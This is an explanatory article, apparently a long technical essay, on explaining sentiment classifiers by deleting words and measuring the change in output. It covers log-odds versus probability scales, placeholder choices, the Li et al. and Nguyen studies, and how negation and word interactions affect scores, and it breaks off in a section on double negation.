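# Explaining sentiment classifiers by deleting words, and where the method fails

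## How deleting a word gives it a score

A sentiment classifier takes a text, such as a film review, and outputs a probability that the text is positive. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and it is hard to tell from their weights why one review gets 0.9 and another 0.2. One of the simplest ways to find out is to delete a word, run the classifier again on the remaining text, and record how much the probability changes. This change is the word's deletion score, and a large drop means that the prediction depended on that word. Researchers have published the technique under the names leave-one-out, occlusion, omission and erasure.

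Such a score can mislead in two ways. Deleting a word may leave a text unlike anything in the classifier's training data, in which case the output may mean very little. A word may also score zero only because the remaining words are enough to produce the same output. How serious either problem is depends partly on seemingly technical choices, such as the scale used to measure the change and what replaces the deleted word.

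### The classifier and its usual test data

Much of the research uses the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of film-review sentences introduced in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013). Socher and colleagues began with 10,662 excerpts from Rotten Tomatoes, half positive and half negative. A parser turned these into 11,855 single sentences and broke each sentence into its grammatical phrases, 215,154 in all. Three people rated each phrase on a slider with 25 positions, from very negative to very positive. The raters mostly used only a handful of the positions, so Socher and colleagues merged the ratings into five classes. A two-class version, SST-2, keeps only the distinction between positive and negative.

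SST is unusual in labeling phrases as well as whole sentences, and this matters for deletion. A classifier trained on SST learns from fragments too, so being short or incomplete does not by itself make a text unlike the training data. But those fragments are all proper phrases, and deleting a word from the middle of a sentence often leaves a string that no parser would have produced as a phrase.

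A two-class classifier computes an unbounded number, the log-odds, and then converts it to a probability. If p is the probability of "positive", the log-odds are z = log(p/(1 − p)), and so p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 0.5, and each equal step away from 0 changes the probability by less than the step before. With more than two classes, the network computes one raw score (a "logit") per class, and the softmax function exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials. If a two-class network also computes one logit per class, the log-odds are the logit for "positive" minus the logit for "negative".

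### The procedure

Write f(x) for the probability of "positive" on the text x. The deletion score of word i is then

f(x) − f(x without word i).

The classifier first runs on the full sentence and outputs a probability. It then runs again once for each word, with only that word deleted. The word's score is the full sentence's probability minus the new one. A sentence of n words therefore takes n + 1 runs.

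A positive score means that the word pushed the prediction towards "positive", since deleting it reduced the probability of that class. A negative score means that the word held the probability down. The probabilities of the two classes add up to one, so a word's score for "negative" is its score for "positive" with the sign reversed. With more classes, a word's scores across all of them still sum to zero, so it cannot count in favour of every class at once. Harbecke (2021), in *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, calls this property "class zero-sum" and treats it as a requirement for a sensible explanation.

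Harbecke describes the procedure as a true black-box method because it uses only the model's predictions and needs no knowledge of its weights or structure. It therefore works equally well on a recurrent network from 2016, a current transformer, and a commercial service that returns only a probability.

Deleting words one at a time takes more computing time than using methods based on gradients (the rates at which the output changes as the input changes slightly). Deletion needs 21 runs for a twenty-word sentence and 301 for a 300-word review, whereas gradient methods score every word with one pass forward through the network and one pass back. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) point out in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* that for a recurrent network, which processes a text word by word, the computing time for deletion grows with the square of the text's length. More words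 mean more runs, and each run is longer. The extra time hardly matters for single sentences, and a computer can process the runs in batches because none depends on another.

### A worked example, and two scales

In an invented classifier, much simpler than any real one, each word adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. "Charming" adds 2, "slow" subtracts 1, and every other word adds nothing. The sentence "a charming but slow film" has log-odds of 1 and a probability of 0.731.

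| Word deleted | Text left over | Log-odds | Probability | Score in log-odds | Score in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | a charming but slow film | 1 | 0.731 | | |
| charming | a but slow film | −1 | 0.269 | +2 | +0.46 |
| slow | a charming but film | 2 | 0.881 | −1 | −0.15 |
| but | a charming slow film | 1 | 0.731 | 0 | 0 |

When the change is measured in log-odds, deleting words recovers exactly the amounts built into the classifier. When it is measured in probability, the signs and the order are still right, but the proportions are not. "Charming" appears three times as influential as "slow", although the classifier was built to make it only twice as influential. This happens because the curve that converts log-odds to probability is S-shaped. Deleting "charming" moves the log-odds from 1 to −1, across the steep middle of the curve, while deleting "slow" moves them from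 1 to 2, where the curve is starting to flatten.

The curve also makes a word's score depend on the rest of the sentence. In the shorter sentence "a charming film", deleting "charming" lowers the probability from 0.881 to 0.5, a score of +0.38. Beside "slow" the same word scored +0.46. Every word adds its fixed amount regardless of its neighbours, and in log-odds "charming" scores +2 both times, so the higher score doesn't mean that the classifier gives the word extra weight next to a criticism.

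Probability is still a useful scale. Users see it, and it shows directly whether deleting a word would move the prediction past 0.5 and change the verdict. If the log-odds fall from 5 to 3, the probability falls only from 0.993 to 0.953, and for many purposes it is right to treat that as a small change. Log-odds are better for studying how the classifier combines evidence, but they do not make a real network additive. Where words affect one another inside the model, deletion scores will depend on context on either scale.

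A third option is to use the raw score for a single class, which differs from the log-odds. Suppose "charming" adds 2 to the raw score for "positive" in one classifier, while in another it adds 1 to "positive" and subtracts 1 from "negative". The two classifiers give the same log-odds and probabilities in every case, but deleting "charming" lowers the raw score for "positive" by 2 in the first and by 1 in the second.

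Arras and colleagues compared raw scores with probabilities on the five-class version of SST. They scored every word both ways, deleted up to three words per sentence in order of score, and measured the change in accuracy on a scale where random deletion counts as 0 and deletion guided by probability scores counts as 100. Raw scores reached 96 for words that supported the right answer, but only 50 for words that worked against it. Arras and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that raw scores don't reflect what happens to the other classes. The test favours probability scores, which come from much the same operation as the test itself. The result also doesn't apply to two-class log-odds, because these take both classes into account.

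*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) brought the method to sentiment analysis with another measure, the relative change in the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability when a word is deleted. (The printed formula has the opposite sign to the reported scores; this description follows the scores.) If the correct label of the example sentence is "positive", the measure gives "charming" +3.19 and "slow" −0.59. These numbers are not directly comparable with those in the table.

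- The sign has a different meaning. A negative score from Li and colleagues says that the model does better without the word, whichever label is the right one. In a hostile review that the classifier reads correctly, "dreadful" gets a positive score from them and a negative one from f(x) − f(x without word i).
- The scale is lopsided. A score can never fall below −1, but it has no upper limit, and the largest that they report is 104. The division makes confident predictions count heavily: a fall from 0.99 to 0.90 gives a score of about 9.5, though the probability has moved by only 0.09.
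- Most of the published figures are averages over all the test examples that contain the word. They describe what the word does for the model in general and may not fit any particular sentence.

### What it means to remove a word

There are several ways to run the classifier "without word i". The simplest is to cut the word out and close the gap, which turns the example into "a but slow film". Another is to keep the word's position but replace its vector (the list of numbers that represents the word in the network) with zeros. A third is to replace the word with a placeholder from the classifier's vocabulary, either the token for unknown words or the padding token used to bring short texts up to a standard length.

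Cutting a word, replacing its vector with zeros, and replacing it with the unknown-word token can give different scores because each changes something besides the word. Cutting moves all later words one position earlier and puts words that were apart next to each other. A zero vector keeps the positions but may not correspond to any word. The unknown-word token occurs in ordinary use, typically in place of rare words, so the classifier may have learned to associate it with positive or negative sentiment.

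Suppose the unknown-word token subtracts 0.5 from the log-odds in the invented classifier. Every score then rises by 0.5, so "charming" gets +2.5, "slow" gets −0.5, and "film", which contributes nothing, gets +0.5. On the probability scale "film" now scores +0.11, nearly as large in magnitude as the score for "slow" in the table. A score computed with a placeholder always compares the word with the placeholder, so it measures the word alone only if the placeholder is neutral, which few people who use the method check.

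The evidence does not show which way of deleting a word is best. Arras and colleagues replaced words with zero vectors rather than cutting them out because an earlier experiment on grammatical agreement had found cutting inferior. But when they tested their scores by deleting words from SST sentences, they cut the words out, and got similar results with zero vectors.

Zero vectors failed badly in another experiment by Arras and colleagues, where the right answer was known in advance. They trained tiny recurrent networks to add or subtract two marked numbers in a longer sequence. For addition, the scores from zeroing matched the two numbers almost perfectly. For subtraction, the correlation with the second number was −0.69, where a perfect method would reach −1, and only about a quarter of the total score fell on the two marked numbers. Arras and colleagues suggest that the networks failed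 when one marked number was missing because every training sequence had contained two. That is probably part of the explanation, but it doesn't account for most of the score falling on irrelevant positions, since zeroing one of those leaves both marked numbers in place. The training sequences also never contained an entry of all zeros, which may have been enough to upset the result.

Deleting a word can break a sentence's grammar, a problem that does not arise with sequences of numbers. Harbecke notes that a classifier that has learned some syntax might respond to the broken grammar itself, so the score would reflect both the missing word and the grammatical error. He proposes filling the gap with words that a language model predicts are likely there.

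### Where the method came from

Deletion scores are older than the neural classifiers people now apply them to. Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko published the idea in 2008 as a way to explain individual predictions of any classifier. Their version compared the original prediction with the average prediction over other values the feature could take, rather than leaving the feature blank. An R package still implements the method, and its description, *Explanation of Predictions for Classification and Regression Models*, warns that the method may miss explanations "expressed redundantly in the model", a general problem that includes redundant words.

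Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus made the technique well known in 2014 with images. They moved a grey square across a picture and plotted the probability of the correct class for each position of the square. The size of the square matters a good deal. In an example from *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017), only the larger squares singled out the main subject of the photograph. Text comes already divided into words, but a phrase like "not very good" still raises the question of how much to remove at once. Li and colleagues applied the method to words in 2016, as well as to single dimensions of word vectors and units inside the network.

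The method is still in everyday use. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents a free Python library for explaining language models distributed through the Hugging Face platform, and occlusion is one of the library's ten methods for scoring parts of an input. Many current models split rare words into pieces, so by default the library scores each word by averaging the scores of its pieces.

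Interpreto also defaults to measuring the change in the raw class score, on the ground that softmax ties the classes together. The sample code on its documentation page, *Occlusion*, uses probabilities instead. Two people can therefore run the library on the same sentence, one with the defaults and one with the sample code, and get different numbers for every word that matters. If all the invented classifier's evidence went into the raw score for "positive", and removing a word added no evidence of its own, "charming" would score +2 with the defaults and +0.46 with the sample code.

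## The case for plain deletion

Supporters of plain deletion argue that the operation is sound because it is an experiment on the classifier itself. They delete a word, run the classifier again, and score the word by the difference between the two outputs. Both outputs come from the classifier, not from a simplified model of it. Supporters can hold this view while accepting that the scores depend on the scale and on what replaces the deleted word.

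### An experiment instead of an assumption

Li and colleagues turned to deletion partly because they were unhappy with gradients. Using a gradient to calculate a word's contribution assumes that the output would keep changing at the same rate until the word was gone. They call this assumption, that the output is a linear combination of the inputs, "overly strong".

The gradient can badly underestimate the effect of deleting a word. In an invented review, "masterpiece" adds 8 to the log-odds and the rest of the text subtracts 2. The log-odds are 6 and the probability is 0.998, where the curve is almost flat, so the gradient predicts that deleting "masterpiece" will lower the probability by 0.02. Deleting it takes the log-odds to −2 and the probability to 0.12, a fall of 0.88. On the log-odds scale the gradient would have been exactly right, because this classifier adds up the contributions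 of its words. A real network may not be additive on any scale, and deletion doesn't require it to be.

Deletion also makes sense to people with no training in machine learning, because it shows whether the output would have been different without a given word. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of methods that explain a model by withholding parts of its input, traces this reasoning to John Stuart Mill's "method of difference," one of his five ways to infer causes. Psychologists call it a subtractive counterfactual. The survey also cites a user study in which people had more trouble with the charts of SHAP, which averages a word's effect over many combinations of the other words, than with simpler explanations. The survey still favors SHAP, because removing one word at a time misses the effects words have in combination.

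Deleting a word tests what the trained classifier relies on, not what the task requires. Li and colleagues found an example of this difference when they erased single dimensions of word vectors instead of words. In networks built on GloVe, a widely used set of pretrained word vectors, the 31st dimension dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the networks, the 26th dimension became dominant. After they removed both and retrained again, accuracy on labeling parts of speech was 0.914, compared with 0.912 at the start. The high score for dimension 31 was correct because the first network did rely on it, but the task could be done just as well without it. Likewise, a high score for "charming" means that this classifier used the word, but another equally accurate classifier might not.

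The view still has firm supporters. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, apply deletion to the passages that a large language model reads before it answers a question. They call it "perhaps the simplest and most interpretable notion of importance" and score each passage by how much the log-probability of the model's answer falls when they remove the passage. They also look for faster ways to get the same scores. Reusing stored calculations saves about half the work, and a smaller model from the same family gives similar scores. Another shortcut is to remove whole paragraphs first, to find the few worth examining sentence by sentence. Combining such shortcuts can make the method more than 300 times faster. But Liu and colleagues judge the shortcuts by how well they reproduce deletion scores, so their results are evidence about how fast deletion can be, not about whether its scores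 are right.

One of their checks does bear on whether the method is right. On a set of questions and answers, they added up the scores of the sentences in each paragraph and compared the total with the score for removing the whole paragraph. The two correlated at 0.97, which suggests that the sentences had little joint effect beyond their separate effects. Words in a phrase depend on each other much more than sentences in a paragraph do, so the result may not hold for words.

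Computing time is a weaker objection to deletion than it used to be. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) studies models that return probabilities over fixed options in a single pass, and reports 1.3 to 3.2 seconds for 512 altered versions of an input. Deleting each word of a 300-word review in turn requires only 301 inputs, including the original. Delaunay also gives a reason to delete words instead of masking them: mask symbols don't appear in the training data of a model trained only to continue text, whereas deletion leaves only ordinary words in the input.

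A deletion score near zero shows only that the output stays about the same when that word is removed and all the others remain. *AISA* (2026), which describes a safety assistant for highway construction, uses single-word deletion to find the words that support a classifier's top prediction. Its guide to the scores treats a score near zero as a sign that the prediction did not depend on the word, which is more than the experiment supports.

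### Three recurrent networks on film reviews

The original evidence for sentiment comes from Li and colleagues, who trained three recurrent networks on the five-class version of SST: a standard recurrent network (RNN); an LSTM, which adds gates that control what the network keeps and discards as it reads; and a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text in both directions. On whole sentences, the RNN's accuracy was 0.453, the LSTM's was 0.501, and the bidirectional LSTM's was 0.526, which beat the 0.510 of the strongest tree-based model they cite.

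They then erased words one at a time. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) describes this as replacing the word's vector with zeros. The table gives their average scores for six of the words.

| Word | Standard RNN | LSTM | Bidirectional LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| greatest | 0.742 | 5.593 | 9.463 |
| wonderful | 0.704 | 3.292 | 9.521 |
| worst | 0.967 | 4.698 | 7.739 |
| hated | 4.338 | 3.512 | 6.557 |
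| love | 0.999 | 1.786 | 1.678 |
| disaster | 0.021 | 3.362 | 3.728 |

The highest-scoring words are the ones a reader would expect. For the bidirectional LSTM, the top three are "masterpiece" (104), "sweetest" (47) and "dreadful" (44). Praise and abuse appear in the same list because scores are measured against the correct label, whatever it is. Li and colleagues also conclude that the more accurate networks are more sensitive to sentiment words, presumably because of their gates. The overall trend is clear despite exceptions such as "love" and "hated" (the latter matters more to the standard RNN than to the plain LSTM).

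The trend is harder to interpret once one works through the formula. Write p for the probability of the correct label with the word in place, q for its probability without the word, and L(p) = −log p for the loss. The formula as printed is (L(p) − L(q))/L(p). This has the wrong sign, since a useful word makes L(q) larger than L(p), and it can't produce a score above 1, let alone 104. Reversing the subtraction solves both problems:

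score = (L(q) − L(p))/L(p) = L(q)/L(p) − 1.

The corrected formula cannot give a score below −1. This fits the published tables, where the lowest value is −0.93, for "effective" in "effective but too-tepid biopic". The formula also rearranges to q = p^(1 + score), which makes a given score easy to interpret. Li and colleagues do not work out the limit or the rearrangement, but both follow by simple arithmetic.

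| Probability with the word | Probability without it | Fall in probability | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.900 | 0.099 | 104 |
| 0.990 | 0.348 | 0.642 | 104 |
| 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 8.0 |
| 0.10 | 0.79 | −0.69 | −0.90 |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | −0.35 | −0.90 |

A score of 104, the one reported for "masterpiece", could mean that deleting the word changed the network's prediction, with the probability of the correct label falling from 0.99 to about 0.35. It could equally mean a fall from 0.999 to 0.9, which would leave the network confident and correct. A word whose deletion lowers that probability from 0.6 to 0.01 also changes the prediction, yet it scores only 8. Dividing by the near-zero loss of a confident network inflates the score, and averaging makes this worse because one or two very confident sentences can account for most of a word's mean score.

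The same effect could explain part of the difference between the networks. Suppose that "greatest" adds 3 to the log-odds of the correct label in each of two two-class networks. In a confident network, deleting it lowers the log-odds from 5 to 2, for a score of 17.9. In a hesitant network, deleting it lowers them from 1 to −2, for a score of 5.8. The hesitant network gets the lower score even though its probability for the correct label falls much further (0.61 against 0.11). Li and colleagues do not report how confident their three networks were, so readers cannot tell from the tables how much of the gap comes from sensitivity to words and how much from confidence.

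Murdoch and colleagues' more basic complaint is that the 2016 work "relied solely on anecdotal evaluation", which seems fair. Li and colleagues present lists and heat maps that look sensible, but this is only evidence that the explanations agree with human expectations. A network could rely on something quite different, and a faithful explanation would then look strange.

### Negative scores and the mistakes behind them

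The negative scores are probably the most useful part of the study, because even the best network gets 47% of the sentences wrong and a negative score identifies a word that the network would do better without. For the bidirectional LSTM, the two lowest scores are −0.90 for "revelatory", in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", and −0.88 for "lacks", in "what it lacks in originality it makes up for in intelligence". "Revelatory" suggests praise in a sentence labeled negative, and "lacks" suggests criticism in a sentence labeled positive.

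Li and colleagues find four patterns in these lists:

- The word describes something in the film's story and expresses no opinion of the film. "Shame" scores −0.84 in a favorable review of a film that "evokes shame" among its characters, and "happy" in "happy ending" is a similar case.
- The context reverses the word's usual sentiment, as in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", which is high praise. "Bonehead" scores −0.82.
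- The word describes something that did not happen, or the reviewer is being ironic. One reviewer kept thinking "i should be enjoying this", and "enjoying" scores −0.81. Another calls lowered expectations "the best way to hope for any chance of enjoying this film", and "best" scores −0.80.
- The word belongs to a concession. "Revelatory" is an example, and so is "pleasing" (−0.72) in "an intermittently pleasing but mostly routine effort".

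All four are failures to account for context, and deletion revealed them without anyone looking inside the networks. A gradient might have revealed many of them too, but Li and colleagues did not compare the two methods.

Some words in the full lists do not fit the four patterns. "Captivating" scores −0.76 in "a captivating cross-cultural comedy of manners", although it is sincere praise in a review labeled positive. This is probably because SST has five classes here and the correct label is "positive", not "very positive", so a strong word of praise can push the network one class too far. In a two-class version, the same word would probably score above zero. A stranger case is a review that consists only of the word "brimful" and a full stop, with a neutral label. "Brimful" scores −0.69 for the LSTM and −0.86 for the standard RNN, so both networks do better on this review when the word is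 deleted. This shows only that they tend to treat a nearly empty text as neutral.

A negative score doesn't prove that the network made a mistake, either. A score of −0.90 fits a rise from 0.10 to 0.79, which corrects a wrong answer, but it also fits a rise from 0.60 to 0.95, where the answer was already right (see the last two rows of the table of probabilities). Li and colleagues print the correct labels but not the networks' predictions, so a reader has to guess which case applies. The technique also needs correct labels, so it can help a developer who has a labeled test set, but not a user who wants to know why a new review got its score.

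### Tests by machine and by people

*Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) provided the missing measurements two years later. Nguyen scored words against the class that the classifier predicted, because in everyday use nobody has the correct label. One dataset had 1,072 film reviews for training and 370 for testing, and the other had newsgroup posts about either Christianity or atheism. Nguyen trained two classifiers on each dataset. On the film reviews, logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word, reached an accuracy of 0.797, and a small neural network reached 0.832.

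Nguyen compared deletion with gradients, random word selection, and LIME. LIME creates hundreds or thousands of altered copies of a text, runs the classifier on them, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Each method ranked the words of a text by how strongly they supported the prediction. Nguyen then deleted the words in that order and recorded what share of the text had to be removed before the prediction switched, since a good ranking should switch it after few deletions.

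In the human test, crowd workers saw the text with the top 10 or 20 words highlighted and guessed what the neural network had predicted, whether or not that prediction was correct. Five workers judged each item, and 445 workers made 8,100 judgments on the film reviews alone. The results for the neural network were as follows.

| Method | Films: share deleted before the switch | Newsgroups: share deleted before the switch | Films: correct guesses | Newsgroups: correct guesses |
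|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 68.4% | 88.8% | 52.2% | 61.6% |
| LIME, 500 samples | 19.7% | 53.3% | 79.8% | 74.0% |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 6.6% | 25.9% | 85.1% | 76.1% |
| Deletion | 6.4% | 26.6% | 86.8% | 74.4% |
| Gradient | 6.4% | 22.3% | 85.1% | 79.0% |

Deletion does far better than chance, and no method clearly beats it on film reviews. On the newsgroups, gradients need significantly fewer deletions than deletion does and also lead to more correct guesses. The assumption of linearity, which deletion avoids, did no visible harm on these texts, so the results give little support to the objection to gradients that began this line of work.

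A finer measure gives the same result. Nguyen deleted the ten top-ranked words one after another and recorded the average fall in the predicted class's probability (the "area over the perturbation curve", or AOPC). On the film reviews with the neural network, deletion scored 0.2440, gradients 0.2439, and LIME with 5,000 samples 0.2425. Deletion scored 0.3724 with logistic regression, but this doesn't mean that it explains logistic regression better than the neural network. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) demonstrates with toy models that the highest and lowest possible scores depend on the model, so only comparisons within one model are safe.

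Such close results may be typical of clear-cut texts. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) compared deletion with four other methods by how much their lists of the 20 most important tokens overlapped. The lists largely agreed for well-defined medical categories and diverged where the classifier was uncertain. Agreement doesn't establish that any of the methods is right, but the pattern suggests that the choice between them matters most on difficult texts.

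Nguyen's automatic tests are biased in favor of deletion scores because the tests also work by deleting words. The human test avoids that bias, but workers can read the review and guess its real sentiment, which is usually also the network's prediction. In a further experiment, Nguyen replaced eight of the gradient method's ten words at random, and workers still guessed right 73.6% of the time on positive reviews that the network had classified correctly.

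The network's mistakes are more informative, because a worker who relies on the review's sentiment will guess the network's label wrong. On positive reviews that the network had classified as negative, workers guessed correctly 35.5% of the time with ten random words and 78.1% with ten words chosen by deletion. This is the best evidence in either study that people can learn something about a classifier from deletion scores that they could not learn from the text. But it doesn't establish which method is better. Deletion did better than gradients with ten words (78.1% to 72.9%), gradients did better with twenty (80.6% to 76.1%), and each figure is based on only 31 reviews.

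An explanation can also be faithful without being useful. For one negative review that the network had classified as positive, deletion picked out ten words that included "hair", "unhappy", "quentin" and "clint". The network had learned from its training reviews to treat "quentin" and "clint" as favorable signs. The explanation may well have been accurate, but most workers guessed wrong. Across the film reviews, the automatic measures were only moderately related to the workers' success, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.37 for AOPC, and on one group of newsgroup posts the relation was reversed.

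Nguyen expected methods that treat words separately to do well on both tasks, because single words are often strong evidence in them, but warned that such methods may not be enough for other tasks. The classifiers also suited deletion. Logistic regression on word weights ignores word order, and Nguyen notes that deletion gives the ideal ranking for this model. The neural network was a plain feedforward one with no component for reading words in sequence, so it probably ignored order too. When a classifier ignores order, deleting a word gives it a slightly smaller collection of words, with no grammar to break. Li and colleagues used networks that read words in order, but they never measured whether the scores were faithful.

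## Why "not" gets a score, and what happens to the word it negates

"Not" expresses hardly any opinion by itself, but adding it to "the film is bad" turns a complaint into mild praise. The deletion method can measure this effect without a special rule for negation, because removing "not" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, and a classifier that handles negation will give the two sentences very different probabilities.

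### Why a word list fails

A sentiment lexicon is a list that gives each word a fixed value, and a text's score is the sum of its words' values. No set of values handles negation correctly. "The film is good" must score higher than "the film is bad", so "good" needs a higher value than "bad". But "the film is not bad" must score higher than "the film is not good", and since these sentences differ only in their last word, "bad" would need the higher value.

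A rule that reverses the value of any word after "not" or "never" would fix this example but fail on others. *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017) compares people's ratings of words with their ratings of the same words after a negator. "Easy", "good" and "better" have similar ratings on their own (0.60, 0.56 and 0.49), but "never easy" is rated −0.11, "never good" −0.54, and "never better" +0.67, which is higher than "better" alone. Negators also lower positive words more, on average, than they raise negative ones. Deletion doesn't need a rule for these differences, because the classifier's outputs already reflect whatever it has learned about "never better".

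### A worked example: "the film is not bad"

Suppose that an invented classifier produces these four probabilities.

| Text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| the film is not bad | 0.80 |
| the film is bad | 0.05 |
| the film is not | 0.40 |
| the film is | 0.50 |

Deleting "not" lowers the probability of a favorable verdict from 0.80 to 0.05, so "not" scores +0.75. Deleting "bad" lowers it from 0.80 to 0.40, so "bad" scores +0.40. The score for "not" makes sense, but the score for "bad" is harder to accept because it makes an unfavorable word appear to support a favorable verdict, more than half as strongly as "not" does.

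One can take the +0.40 at face value. The sentence praises the film by denying a fault, so deleting the word that names the fault removes the praise. When "not" is present, "bad" raises the probability of "positive". On this reading, the score is accurate for this sentence but implies nothing about "bad" in other sentences.

A skeptic would answer that the number comes from a broken text. Reviewers do not write "the film is not" and stop, so training has done little to determine the classifier's output there. If it returned 0.10 instead of 0.40, "bad" would score +0.70, and if it returned 0.75, "bad" would score +0.05. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its inputs, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list the meaning of a feature's absence among the choices that define such a method, and conclude that no method is free of such assumptions. Plain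 deletion assumes that the text left after removing a word is a fair comparison, which is reasonable for "not" here but poor for "bad".

Both readings are partly right. The size of the score depends on the fragment, but the sign is fairly reliable, since "bad" scores above zero whenever the output on "the film is not" is below 0.80. There is also evidence that the sign can be positive without broken grammar. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) uses a hand-built classifier that calls a review positive if it contains "good", or if it contains both "not" and "bad". This classifier only checks which words are present, so broken grammar cannot affect its output. LIME, which also removes words, still gives "bad" and "not" the same positive weight.

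Murdoch and colleagues regard this kind of result as a fault. In "used to be my favorite", part of a hostile Yelp review, deletion and three other methods rate "favorite" as neutral or strongly negative, although a simple additive model trained on the same kind of reviews treats it as one of the more positive words. They designed contextual decomposition, which scores words and phrases apart from their context, so that words like "favorite" would keep a positive score. But a negative deletion score is not necessarily wrong. "Favorite" can be a positive word to the classifier and still make this particular review more negative, because "used to be" needs a positive word to reverse.

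### The interaction, and why it counts twice

The four probabilities also show the effect of each word alone. "The film is" scores 0.50. Adding only "not" lowers the score to 0.40, a contribution of −0.10, and adding only "bad" lowers it to 0.05, a contribution of −0.45. If these contributions simply added up, the full sentence would score −0.05, which is impossible for a probability. It actually scores 0.80, and the difference of +0.85 is the interaction, the effect the two words have only in combination.

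| Word | Alone | Interaction | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | −0.10 | +0.85 | +0.75 |
| bad | −0.45 | +0.85 | +0.40 |

Deleting either word also removes the interaction between them, so each word's deletion score is its own contribution plus the whole interaction. Both words get positive scores, even though each is slightly or strongly negative alone.

The same holds for any number of words. Write f(T) for the output when only the words in the set T remain. The interaction of a set S is

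I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) f(T), summed over all subsets T of S,

where |S| is the number of words in S. For a single word, this is the word's own contribution. For two words i and j it is f(i and j) − f(i) − f(j) + f(neither), which gives 0.80 − 0.40 − 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.85 in the example. Game theorists call I(S) the Harsanyi dividend. The definition guarantees that the output on the full text equals the sum of I(S) over every set of its words, including the empty set. The output without word i is the sum over every set that does not contain i. Subtracting one from the other leaves

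deletion score of i = the sum of I(S) over every set S that contains i.

Deng, Zou and colleagues prove this identity in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) for the case where deleting an input means replacing it with a fixed baseline value. Their proof expands the network's output as a Taylor series, which requires a smooth function. The subtraction above needs no calculus, so the identity also holds when words are cut out and when the classifier is not smooth.

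The identity explains why deletion scores do not add up to the change in the output. In the example they sum to 1.15, although the probability rose only 0.30, from 0.50 to 0.80. The excess of 0.85 is the interaction between "not" and "bad", which is counted in both words' scores. An interaction among three words would count three times. Deng and colleagues illustrate this with a function that recognizes a study room. A book adds 3 to the output, and a book, a desk and a lamp together add another 2. The total is 5, but the deletion scores are 5 for the book, 2 for the desk and 2 for the lamp, a sum of 9.

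Deng and colleagues count this against deletion, because one of their three principles for a faithful method is that it should divide each effect among the inputs exactly once. (Shapley values, which split an interaction equally among its words, satisfy this principle.) The objection is sound if deletion scores are read as shares of the prediction, as they are in a tool that displays them as percentages of the verdict. It has less force if each score is read as the result of a separate experiment, because the effects of deleting "not" and deleting "bad" then don't need to add up to any particular total.

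More awkwardly, a single score combines a huge number of terms. A twenty-word sentence has 1,048,576 sets of words, and each word belongs to half of them. The example avoids this only by keeping "the film is" fixed. Deng and colleagues found that own contributions and pairs were enough to reproduce deletion scores to within 2.5% on average in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. But their baseline was the same image with random noise added. Removing a word is probably a much larger change, so terms for three or more words may matter more.

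The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. The additive classifier behind "a charming but slow film" has no interactions in log-odds, but in probability "charming" and "slow" have an interaction of +0.08, which comes entirely from the S-shaped curve that converts log-odds to probability. The interaction in "not bad" is present in log-odds too. "Not" alone contributes −0.41 and "bad" alone −2.94. Adding them would give the sentence a probability of 0.03, but the classifier gives it 0.80.

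### When the classifier does not negate

A classifier that ignores "not" might give "the film is not bad" and "the film is bad" the same output of 0.05. "Not" then scores zero, which correctly reflects a fault in the classifier. *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models* (2026) reports a model of roughly this kind. When the testers inserted negations, the model often failed to reverse its prediction, apparently because it relied on the sentiment words themselves. Its confidence also tended to fall after any kind of edit, even when the label stayed the same. A small score for "not" may therefore reflect a change in the text and have little to do with negation.

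A large score doesn't prove that a classifier handles negation either. Suppose a purely additive classifier treats "not" as a very negative word, with −4 in log-odds, while "good" adds 2 and "bad" subtracts 2. Deleting "not" from "not good" raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.88, so "not" scores −0.76, as it might in a classifier that handles negation perfectly. The additive classifier's error shows up in "not bad", where "not" scores −0.12 but should score well above zero.

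BERT, a transformer model from 2018, may do something similar. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (2020) traces how each word's influence passes through the network in two phrases that BERT classifies correctly. In "not good", the two words did not interact inside the network, and "not" pushed towards "negative" much more strongly than "good" did. In "not bad", "not" counted against the correct answer, while "bad" interacted with "not" in an internal layer and had a large positive influence. The paper suggests that BERT treats "not" as a negative word by default, and as a negation only before a negative adjective. Two phrases are weak evidence for a general rule, but they show why checking only "not good" is risky. A developer should compute the interaction in both phrases. It should be strongly negative in "not good" and strongly positive in "not bad".

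### Double negation, scope, and negation inside words

Deleting single words can be misleading when a text has two negations, even if every shortened text is fluent. An example is "I would not say the film is not funny", again with invented probabilities.

| Text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| I would not say the film is not funny | 0.65 |
| I would say the film is not funny | 0.10 |
| I would not say the film is funny | 0.12 |
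| I would say the film is funny | 0.90 |

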